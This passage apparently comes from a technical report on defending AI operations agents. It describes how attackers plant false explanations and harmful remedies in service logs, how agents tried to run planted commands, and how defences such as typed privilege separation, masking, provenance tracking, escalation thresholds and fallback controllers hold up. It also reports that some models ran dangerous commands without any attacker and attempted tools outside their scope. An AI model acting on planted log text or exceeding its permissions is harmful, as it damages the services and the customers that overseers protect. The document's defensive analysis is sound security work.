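An attacker can also cause a wrong diagnosis. Services record much of what outsiders send them. If someone tries to log in to a shop with a username that doesn't exist, the shop may copy that name into its error log, whatever text it contains. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists other fields that outsiders fill in, including request parameters, the names of stored files and the text a browser uses to identify itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls telemetry "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

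A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model will read. An attacker who puts them on a website has to wait for a model to visit the page, but Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that delivery through telemetry is automatic because the service logs the attacker's requests anyway.

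### Attacks on operations agents

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do with access only to a service's public interface and no knowledge of the agent behind it. The services had no real fault, but the attacker's requests caused errors and left text in the telemetry that gave a false explanation and a harmful remedy. The remedies were to add an untrusted source of software, downgrade a program to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting.

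The agents adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of 180 trials, which covered three demonstration applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Ordinary prompt injections, such as text telling the agent to ignore its instructions, never worked in the one configuration where the researchers tried them, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. A false explanation is harder to recognise because it seems to help with the agent's task. Some agents made it more convincing by adding true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server.

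Newer models resist planted commands better, but unevenly. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 32 cloud records containing planted commands, five times each, and intercepted the commands they tried to run. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet recognised an attack in 71.9% of trials but still tried to run some other dangerous command in 19.4%. It tried no dangerous commands when the records were harmless, so the planted text probably influenced it.

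Some models ran dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so in 44% of trials with harmless records and Opus in 18%. Some of these records described repairs that engineers had already finished.

### What separation prevents

In Shah's tests, one agent both read the records and had the tools to run commands. When told to report findings without fixing anything, four models never ran the planted commands and three others ran them in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran them in 30%. Removing the tools would have reduced the rate to zero for all eight models.

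A reading component without write access can still pass the attacker's text to a component that has it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) block this route in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* by letting the reader send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold a sentence. They also cap the length of lists, since a long series of numbers could encode text. In their bug-fixing agent, the reader turns a bug report into a category, a file number and line numbers, and the component that edits the code never sees the report. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three of their case studies.

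In the payment incident, the reader might send "memory exhaustion", "release 52" and a confidence of 0.9. Planted text could recommend installing a program from an unknown address, but the record has no field for the address, and the action envelope contains no action that installs programs. The text can still influence which permitted action the system takes, but it can't add a new one.

A free-text summary removes much of this protection. Pandey and Bhujang tested the small model GPT-4o-mini on security logs containing text that imitated the end of a log and a final verdict. Without defences, this text distorted 96% of summaries but only 17% of classifications. AOI's Compressor also writes summaries, the kind of task that proved most vulnerable.

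### A false diagnosis in the correct format

Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from the attacks they aim to stop. Restricting output to a fixed list of values keeps commands out, but misleading data can still lead the model to choose the wrong value. When Pandey and Bhujang forced the model's output into fixed forms and marked log fields as untrusted, average attack success fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. But when the planted text was written as if it came from an administrator, the model still labelled 33% of malicious log entries as harmless.

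In the payment service, imagine that release 53 has fixed the cache and release 54 has closed a security hole that let customers read each other's receipts. An attacker who wants the hole back sends requests that fail and leave a false explanation in the log, blaming a memory problem in release 54. The explanation is plausible because release 52 had one. The diagnosing component accepts it, and the deciding component adds a request:

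| Field | Value | Check that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Memory exhaustion | It is on the list of known causes |
| Service | Payment | It belongs to this incident |
| Suspected release | 54 | It is running |
| Start of the problem | 14:20 | It is later than the release |
| Confidence | 0.9 | It lies between 0 and 1 |
| Requested action | Roll back to release 53 | It is approved, available and compatible |

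The consistency check that He and Yu propose could also approve this request. If the model's view of the system includes the planted log entry, the request and its justification are both consistent with that view.

An independent measurement stops the rollback. Before acting on a diagnosis of memory exhaustion, the gate reads memory use directly from the platform and requires at least one copy to be above 90%. All six copies are near 50%, the same as before the alert, so the gate blocks the request and calls an engineer.

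A postcondition would give weaker protection here, because the attacker also controls the symptom. If the attacker stops sending the failing requests soon after the rollback, errors fall, and a check on errors alone would pass even though the rollback only reopened the security hole. A better postcondition compares the first copy moved to release 53 with the five still running release 54. If errors fall equally in both groups, the release probably wasn't the cause, and the system should undo the change. But during the comparison, about a sixth of requests reach the vulnerable copy, and undoing the change can't take back receipts the attacker has already read.

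Attackers can manipulate measurements too, for example by sending heavy traffic to push up memory use. Comparing several sources makes deception harder. *HunterAgent* (2026) reconstructs intrusions from several kinds of records. When an attacker forged network records, its precision fell by 8.7 percentage points, although checks against other records offset part of the effect.

### Permissions tied to a person and an incident

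Narrower permissions limit how far a false diagnosis can spread. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system from Microsoft for cloud network operations. Each request carries the identity of the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and its context, such as the incident that triggered it. If *U* is the set of actions the person may take, *R* the set the agent's role permits and *C* the set the context permits, the agent may take only the actions in

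*U* ∩ *R* ∩ *C*,

the actions that all three sets have in common. The person's permissions are therefore only an upper limit, whereas Kiro reportedly received all of them.

The system checks every request at five levels. For a payment rollback, they might look like this:

| Level | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Platform | The requester belongs to the payment operations group |
| Tool | It may use the deployment tool but not the order database |
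| Function | It may roll back a release but not delete a service |
| Parameter | The service must be "payment", in one named region |
| Context | The incident must still be open |

Rules at the parameter level matter because a permitted function can be harmless for one target and disastrous for another. The teams that own each tool write its rules, since they know which parameter values are dangerous.

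The agents can't directly change network devices or the core platform. When they identify a repair, they pass it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. Over eight months, with more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra permissions. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or about one a day. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they had hallucinated abilities.

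The count of zero covers only writes that the rules forbade. The rollback to release 53 would satisfy all five levels in the table, so it would count as authorised. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their parameter rules match text patterns and can't express every condition about meaning, and that they haven't fully solved the problem of trust when one agent's output becomes another's input. The delegating person also needs an active session, which is awkward for incidents at night.

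### Filtering text or tracking its origin

The simplest filters, which look for suspicious text, performed badly on telemetry. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed every false explanation, and a third detector, DataSentinel, missed 85%. Shah found that Microsoft's detector caught one of 32 planted commands and Google's caught none, although both caught the same commands when they appeared outside a log. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the text look routine.

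Pasquini and colleagues propose a filter called AIOpsShield that doesn't have to judge whether text is malicious, and no attack succeeded against it. Before deployment, it sends a harmless marker through the service's public inputs and finds which telemetry fields the marker reaches. In operation, it replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so an agent can still see that one user caused forty errors.

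AIOpsShield made little measured difference to the agent's success rate when there was no attack. On 12 such tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 without it. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so the test could easily miss a moderate drop in success. Masking can also hide the real cause of a failure. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashes the payment service, the agent sees only a label in place of the name, although an engineer can still read the original log. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes removing free text earlier by having services emit typed records.

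AIOpsShield can miss inputs it didn't identify during set-up, and it doesn't cover other material the agent reads. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical power-grid assistant whose manuals or update channel an attacker has compromised. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it.

Other designs let components use untrusted data but keep track of where it came from. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every component and every piece of information a trust level. A component may read information less trusted than itself, but can't act on that information until a verifier has checked it and raised its trust level. For the false memory diagnosis, the platform's memory reading could serve as that check.

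CaMeL, a design for single agents, separates planning from reading untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes the untrusted data but can't call tools, and the software running the program records where each value came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In one test, a database agent returned planted text, which the orchestrator correctly treated as data. But the orchestrator then put the text into a message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed private records to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

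They also prove that protecting each agent separately isn't enough in general. The proof assumes a hierarchy of agents, at least one source of untrusted data, and agents that can use one tool's result in a call to another. If the agent that reads the data has an agent below it, some request will make it pass the data down as an instruction. If it has an agent above it, some request will make that agent send the data back down as part of a new instruction. Splitting an agent therefore creates a new place where data can turn into instructions.

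Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The table compares its results with those of the filters.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded or escaped detection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text detectors, in Pasquini and colleagues' tests | 85% to 100% escaped detection | No clean text flagged |
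| Masking with AIOpsShield | None succeeded | One more failed run in 36 |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% succeeded, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points of task success; 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Multi-CaMeL | None succeeded | A further 3.2 points; 0.85 for the two strongest models |

The tests used different tasks and attacks, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences directly. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tracking, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 let through 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model may succeed more often than the fixed attacks in their benchmark.

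Masking looks like the better first step for operations agents because it adds little overhead and doesn't restrict the investigation. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees the data, whereas the most accurate diagnosing agents choose each query after reading the previous result. Tracking is better suited to the path from diagnosis to action, which is shorter and more predictable.

Even in an approved program, untrusted data can determine which branch runs. If the program includes "if memory is exhausted, roll back the release", a false report of memory exhaustion can trigger the rollback. The condition is safer if it uses the platform's own memory reading instead of the diagnosis.

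## When should control pass on, and to what?

Blocking the false rollback keeps the security hole closed, but payment requests are still failing and an engineer has to find out why. Every handover like this delays a repair, and some of those repairs would have worked. But a system that never hands over will eventually make a serious mistake with nobody watching. A short calculation shows whether the system should hand over a given action.

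### The threshold for acting alone

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is right. Let *B* be what a right action gains compared with handing the decision over, and *H* what a wrong one costs compared with handing over. The expected gain from acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*,

while handing over scores zero by definition. Acting is therefore better only if

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The gain from a right action and the harm from a wrong one can both be measured in minutes of outage, with other kinds of harm converted into the same unit. If restarting one copy of the payment service saves 10 minutes when it works and adds 5 when it fails, the threshold is 5/(5 + 10), or about 0.33. The restart is then worth trying even if it will probably fail, as long as its chance of working is above that threshold.

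A database failover, which moves all work from the main order database to a standby copy, might save 30 minutes. But if the standby has fallen behind, the latest orders disappear, and staff may need days to reconstruct them. With *B* at 30 and *H* at 3,000, the threshold is 3,000/3,030, or 0.99.

An undo lowers the threshold. Suppose the system can reverse a wrong failover 95% of the time, which leaves a cost of 5 from the interruption, while the other 5% still cost 3,000. The expected cost of a wrong failover becomes

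0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 154.75,

and the threshold falls to 154.75/184.75, or about 0.84. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the cases in which the undo fails, so making the undo more reliable helps much more than making it cheaper. An undo that works 99% of the time would bring the threshold down to 0.54.

A lower threshold is also easier to justify with evidence. To be 95% confident that its system chooses correctly more than 99% of the time, a team would need about 300 comparable failovers in a row without a mistake, and few services have that many failovers in their lifetime. For a threshold of 84%, the team would need about 17.

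The value of *B* depends on who receives the decision. If the on-call engineer takes an hour longer at night, *B* for the restart rises from 10 to 70, and the threshold drops from 0.33 to 0.07. A company that cuts its on-call team therefore makes autonomous action look better without improving the agent. The rule correctly compares the agent with the available help, but it doesn't measure whether that help is adequate.

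When *p* is just below the threshold, running a one-minute query to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses is often better than acting or handing over immediately.

#### When the probability is wrong

The rule fails if *p* is badly calibrated. Imagine that a system reports a probability of 0.995 for each of its proposed failovers but is right in only 90% of them. Without an undo, the rule predicts an average gain of about 15 minutes per failover. The real result is

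0.90 × 30 − 0.10 × 3,000 = −273,

an average loss of 273 minutes. The restart tolerates a much larger error. If the system reports 0.9 and is right 60% of the time, each restart still gains 4 minutes on average. Overconfidence therefore does most harm where the threshold is high, and those are usually the actions with the fewest past cases to check it against.

A system can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about rare faults, because common faults dominate the average. *p* also has to refer to the action, but a diagnosing model usually reports confidence in a cause. A model may correctly assign a 95% probability to the main database failing without having any information about whether the standby is up to date.

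Zhao and colleagues recommend basing escalation on calibrated confidence, but calibration is hard to guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a gate that admits or rejects infrastructure changes proposed by AI agents, acknowledges that the gate's judgement of a change's meaning remains probabilistic and depends on calibration. An attacker can also supply the confidence score, as with the 0.9 attached to the false memory diagnosis.

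### Triggers that ignore the model's confidence

Designers can add conditions for passing on control that fixed code can check without relying on the model's reported confidence. Malik's system for Azure's network uses versions of all six conditions in the table, along with the agents' own confidence. The rules for the payment service are illustrative.

| Trigger | Possible rule for the payment service | What it can miss |
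|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No earlier incident had this combination of alerts | A new problem that looks like an old one |
| Blast radius | The action could affect more than one of the six copies | Damage through a dependency that the service map omits |
| Failed postcondition | Latency is above the objective ten minutes after a repair | Harm that no postcondition measures |
| Repeated attempts | Two repairs have failed in this incident | A first attempt that does all the damage |
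| Timeout | A component has not replied for 60 seconds | A prompt but wrong reply |
| Disagreement | Two components name different causes | A common-cause error |

Malik's system estimates an action's blast radius by working out which services and customers a failure would affect, whether the remaining devices could carry the load, and whether other work in progress would add to the effect. If the estimate is over the limit, the system blocks the action and calls a person, regardless of the planning agent's confidence.

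The limit on attempts is harder to set. Brooker (2022) argues from his work at AWS, in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, that retries mostly make things worse in real distributed systems, because overload tends to trigger them and they add to it. An agent that keeps restarting an overloaded service can do the same. But in Clark and colleagues' tests, STRATUS recovered from most of its wrong diagnoses by trying again, and a limit of two attempts would probably have prevented many of those repairs. A lower limit makes sense if the agent can't undo one attempt before making the next.

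Esposito and colleagues propose a further trigger of this kind, an "autonomic threshold" that limits the number of high-risk actions in a plan. They suggest that some kinds of action could count for more than others. But they let a language model assess the risk, so a model that underrates a dangerous action would keep the count below the limit.

Some triggers fail because they are too narrow. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives an example from the October 2025 outage. Engineers had designed the support website to bypass an account-data system whenever that system's responses failed. During the outage the system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass never started and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. A timeout has the same weakness, because it can't detect an invalid response that arrives on time.

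More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six fired needlessly in 5% of incidents, independently of the others, about 26% of incidents would go to a person without good reason. A team can estimate its own rate by running the triggers on past incidents.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture is a well-established way for control engineers to use a component they can't verify. A complex controller runs the system while a simple, verified one stands by, and a monitor switches control between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea using a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and bubble sort, which is slow but provably correct.

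The fast program may rearrange the items but can't add, change or delete any. When it finishes, a checker reads through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a person took the fast program's place.

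A sorted list is easy to check, but nobody can look at one steering command and prove that it is the best one. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, allowing a command only if the simple controller could still recover from the state that follows. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control rules, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the older rules can handle.

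In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied this to neural networks that balanced a pendulum and drove a small rover. For the pendulum, they estimated the region from which the simple controller could bring the pole back upright, and the monitor has to take control from the network before the pole leaves that region. The monitor and the simple controller run in a separate, isolated part of the computer, so a crash or an intrusion on the network's side can't disable them. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for switching back to the network than for switching away from it.

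For the payment service, the simple controller could be a short program that limits checkout's retries and restarts any copy whose memory use passes 90%, one copy at a time. It can't diagnose anything, but it doesn't have to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex requires the safe controller only to maintain or recover safety, not to match the other controller's functions.

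Even while everything is going well, the agent should not put the service in a state that the simple controller can't handle. Restarting copies of the service will usually keep it running after a poor choice of release, but it can't repair an order database that the agent has converted to a new format. So the conversion needs a person's approval, even if the agent is almost certain that it is right.

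Sha says engineers have to verify that the complex component can't corrupt the simple one or the switch, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works despite the faults it is meant to handle. Operations teams can easily miss the first of these. A restart script that needs the agent's credentials, or runs on the machines that are failing, will be unavailable when it is needed. The model itself can also fail, for instance when its provider has an outage. Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, describe small devices that rely on a model in the cloud and revert to a fixed local mode when the connection drops.

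A second copy of the same model would be a poor reserve because it would have the same software faults. *GURU* (2026) describes a design in which a rules engine chooses between learned agents and validated solvers. It cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

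#### What does not carry over

A pendulum has few variables and known equations of motion, so engineers can calculate the region in which the simple controller works. Nobody has such equations for a payment service and the dozens of services around it. An operations team has to approximate the region with a list of conditions, and the list may be incomplete.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents built on language models fail through faulty reasoning and broken protocols rather than hardware faults or explicit logic errors, and describes adapting Simplex to them as an open question. A monitor that tracks memory and latency will catch many consequences of bad reasoning, but will miss those that affect neither.

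One of the design's main attractions is that a team can replace the model without repeating the safety argument, provided the argument depends only on the gate and the reserve controller. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that nobody had stated the precise conditions under which this holds, and that a widely used certification pattern violates them. In operations, a team could lose this advantage by tuning its gate to the mistakes that one model tends to make.

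### Why a service may have no safe place to stop

When an automated car can't or shouldn't continue a trip, its last resort is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls this state the minimal risk condition.

In that standard, a Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor asks the person in the car to take over, and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds to give them time. A Level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition on its own. SAE's levels are unrelated to the authority levels L0 to L4 for operations agents, but the same distinction applies to those agents. An agent whose last resort is to page an engineer depends on somebody answering, just as the Level 3 car depends on the person taking over.

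Even for a car, stopping is not always safe. In *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, a car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull over to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) finds the term ambiguous because it could mean either the state a vehicle can reach or the state it should reach.

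The same ambiguity affects the term "mitigated risk condition" in a new UN regulation on automated driving, which the United Nations (2026) will treat as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but the possible stopping places include a live traffic lane. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the reporting rules, notes that manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place.

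Stopping a car removes the energy that makes it dangerous, but stopping the payment service causes the harm the agent was supposed to prevent. Leaving the service alone isn't safe either, because memory keeps filling, customers keep sending requests, and a half-finished change may leave three copies on one release and three on another. The right choice also depends on the business. A shop can accept an order now and charge the card later, but a stock exchange that holds orders for an hour will execute them at the wrong price.

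The nearest equivalent to the hard shoulder is a holding state that engineers choose in advance for each service. For the payment service, fixed code could freeze all automated changes, limit retries, and let checkout accept orders while it stores the payments for later. This state can last only a limited time, because at 120 calls a second the queue grows by 432,000 payments an hour. Engineers also need to plan what happens when the queue is full.

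A service can be built to make holding easier. Amazon's cloud sends access credentials to its virtual machines ahead of time, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so a failure in the delivery system doesn't immediately stop anything. In the October 2025 outage, virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy while customers couldn't start new ones.

### The fallback ladder

A fallback ladder lists these mechanisms in order, with the condition for moving to each one. The ladder below is for the payment service and uses illustrative time limits. A real team would base its limits on how quickly its own incidents do damage.

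| Step | Trigger | Time limit | Authority | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undo | A postcondition fails | 2 minutes | Restore the recorded state of one service | The agent may try once more, with new evidence |
| 2. Simpler controller | The undo or a second repair fails, or a component times out | 10 minutes | Limit retries and restart one copy at a time | The agent resumes after 30 minutes within the objective |
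| 3. Advice only | The incident is novel, the blast radius is too large, components disagree, or step 2 runs out of time | Until an engineer takes over | The agent may read and recommend; the simpler controller keeps running | An engineer restores write access |
| 4. On-call engineer | Step 3 begins | 10 minutes to accept the call | Any change that the engineer's role permits | The engineer closes the incident |
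| 5. Wider response team | Nobody accepts the call, several services are failing, or orders are missing | 15 minutes to accept | Stop all releases or move traffic to another region | The team's leader returns control to the on-call engineer |
| 6. Holding state | Nobody answers, or the harm is growing faster than people can act | Until the payment queue is full | Fixed code freezes changes and stores payments | Only a person can end it |

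With these limits, an incident that nobody answers reaches the holding state within 37 minutes of the undo starting. The steps are also ordered from least to most disruptive. An undo affects one service for two minutes, while the holding state affects every customer.

Only one step should have write access at any time. When the engineer accepts the call, the simpler controller has to stop making changes, or it may restart a copy that the engineer is inspecting. Passing the lock to the engineer when they take over responsibility prevents this. The time limits are then important because, without them, an engineer who accepts a call and then loses their connection would keep the lock.

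In some incidents, the system should skip steps. If accepted orders are missing or the telemetry looks like an attack, an undo may destroy evidence or reopen a security hole, so the system should freeze its changes and call people immediately. A person should also be able to jump to any step by hand, as a kill switch allows for the whole agent.

The conditions for returning control to the agent are stricter than those for taking it away, for the reason Nesti and colleagues give. Without the 30-minute rule at step 2, the agent might resume when latency improved and repeat its bad repair, and control would pass back and forth every few minutes. Zhao and colleagues apply the same principle over longer periods. They treat an agent's authority as reversible, and would return the agent to shadow mode after a rise in unsupported actions or a change in what the telemetry covers. The agent would regain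 write access only after new tests on past incidents and small live changes.

The ten minutes at step 4 cover only the time for the engineer to accept the call. Understanding the incident can take much longer, and the advice from step 3 may help or mislead the engineer.

### Automatic demotion in Azure's network

Malik describes a production system that moves control up and down in this way. An intake agent classifies each incident and checks whether the system is allowed to handle it. A planning agent chooses a likely cause and writes a plan that includes conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent locks the device, records its state and makes the changes, and a verification agent then watches for a relapse over a set period. If any agent fails to reply in time, the coordinating software calls a person.

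The system can work at five trust levels:

- **Level 0, advisory:** the agent suggests an action and a person carries it out.
- **Level 1, supervised:** the agent acts after a person approves.
- **Level 2, monitored:** the agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards.
- **Level 3, autonomous:** the agent handles approved categories of incident with no human involvement.
- **Level 4, self-improving:** the agent can also refine its own procedures.

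To gain a level, the agent has to meet a threshold on each of five measures throughout a minimum period. The measures are its success rate, its speed, the share of its actions that are needless or incorrect, how often it rolls back a change, and how often people override it.

Demotion is automatic and relies on circuit breakers, which are rules that stop an activity after too many failures. If failures in one category pass a limit within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to giving advice. Frequent overrides by engineers trigger a review.

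With a separate breaker for each category, the agent can lose authority over router upgrades, say, but keep it over failed cables. But these breakers react slowly to rare faults. If a breaker trips after four failures and the fault occurs once a week, the agent can fail for a month before losing authority. For rare and expensive actions, one failure should be enough to trip the breaker.

A Level 4 agent writes new procedures, but it earned its promotion with earlier ones, so its record is weaker evidence about the new ones. Zhao and colleagues advise revoking a promotion whenever the evidence, the interface or the range of permitted situations changes materially, and a self-improving agent could meet that condition every week.

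#### What the reported results can support

According to Malik, the system resolves over 90% of incidents without human help when the type of failure is well understood. It took needless action in under 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. Repairs that used to take hours now take minutes. Malik also reports no critical incidents and no action that exceeded its predicted blast radius.

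These results are encouraging, especially since so few production results have been published for systems with write access. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. After 300 actions without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 1%, whereas after 300,000 it would almost certainly be below 0.001%. The paper also doesn't name the categories behind the 90%, and the system received authority over those categories because it did well in them. If the incidents left to people are harder, the gain in speed may partly reflect that difference in difficulty.

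If the agent resolves 90% of incidents in its categories, demoting it when the global breaker trips suddenly leaves engineers with ten times as many of those incidents to handle. The breaker trips when failures are rising everywhere, which is when engineers have the least time to spare.

### The case against fallbacks

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses fallback in ordinary software. Gabrielson defines fallback as using a different mechanism to get the same result, as distinct from failover, which repeats the same task on another copy of the system.

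His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's shopping site had begun to show delivery times next to each product. The database that held them couldn't keep up, so engineers added a cache to every web server. As a fallback, a server whose cache failed would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too because they used the same database.

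Without the fallback, customers would merely have seen pages without delivery times. Gabrielson draws several objections from such cases:

- Engineers can't easily test a fallback, because the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines failing together, are hard to reproduce.
- A bug in it can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works.
- It often puts a sudden new load on something else.
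- If it were as good as the normal method, the company would use it all the time, so it makes the service worse when something is already going wrong.

He also thinks that engineers usually do more good by spending that effort on the main system. His earlier essay *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006) treats the number of modes in a distributed system as one of the most important measures of its complexity. The ladder does badly by that measure, because its six steps and five trust levels combine to give up to 30 modes, most of which would rarely occur.

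#### Replies

Most steps of the ladder attempt less than the agent does, which is part of the answer. The cache fallback failed because it tried to deliver the same information by a more fragile route. Leaving the delivery times off the page would have reduced the load on the database. The simpler controller and the holding state similarly take work away from a struggling service, by limiting retries and freezing changes. This suggests testing whether each step adds load to anything when every service uses it at once. Calling the on-call engineer fails that test, as the tenfold increase above shows, but grouping related incidents before calling anyone would help.

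Gabrielson's solution is to use the fallback all the time. A service can run both methods continuously and choose between their answers at random, so that faults in either one appear during normal operation. He calls a fallback used this way failover. An operations team could let the simpler controller handle a random tenth of its memory incidents, and send a few routine cases to engineers even when the agent could resolve them. Some of those incidents will last longer, but the team will know that the fallbacks work. A team can't put its live service into the holding state every week, so that step needs drills.

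Gabrielson's advice to improve the main system is harder to follow for agents. Engineers can make a database more reliable by known methods, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model's diagnosis as reliable as a database. If an agent with no planned fallback fails, somebody notices the outage and starts to improvise, which is itself a fallback. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are unavoidable. When an airport's display boards fail, for example, staff have to write the gates on whiteboards, even though this is slow and leads to mistakes.

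### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The outage that blocked the support website began in a system of separate components, all ordinary automation without a language model. DynamoDB is an Amazon database that many of the company's other services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. AWS had split the maintenance of DynamoDB's DNS records between two types of component for availability. A Planner selects which servers the records should point to and writes a plan. Three Enactors, each in a different group of data centres, apply the plans independently.

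The race that caused the outage was between two Enactors. As AWS reconstructs it, the failure went like this:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
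4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair them by hand. Zheng and colleagues' experiments show the same weakness in step 1, since a check gives no protection if the write happens later. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) write that individually acceptable decisions can conflict through shared state, or rest on assumptions that have since changed. They found no unified method for assuring such combinations, and they propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and watching for changes that invalidate them.

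Three Enactors protected the system against the loss of a data centre but not against a flaw in how they worked together. All three were stuck at once, so control had to pass to people. Engineers found the cause 50 minutes after the outage began and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. They also had to repair internal tools that the outage had broken. Engineers can do little with the authority to fix a service if their tools depend on it, so a fallback that ends with people has to include tools that work without that service.

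Later stages of the outage support both sides of the argument about fallbacks. After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages physical servers for EC2, Amazon's virtual-machine service, tried to renew its connections to all of them. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies and then, almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered, limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

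An automatic fallback then made things worse. Health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, were failing even though some of the machines were healthy. The automation took capacity out of service, which left some applications with too little. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way.

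AWS also switched off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide. It would turn them on again only after fixing the race condition and adding further protection against applying an incorrect plan.

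## Can people take over well when they are called?

Engineers restored DynamoDB's records by hand, and most fallback ladders rely on someone being able to do the same. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from process plants and cockpits to argue that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which tends to include the most difficult cases. Operators also lose practice for those cases, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often.

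Suppose five engineers share 200 payment incidents a year, or 40 each. If an agent resolves 90% of them, each engineer handles only the four a year that the agent could not resolve.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators running a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An engineer who answers a page at night starts without that picture. If the engineer needs half an hour to build one, 216,000 payment calls arrive in that time.

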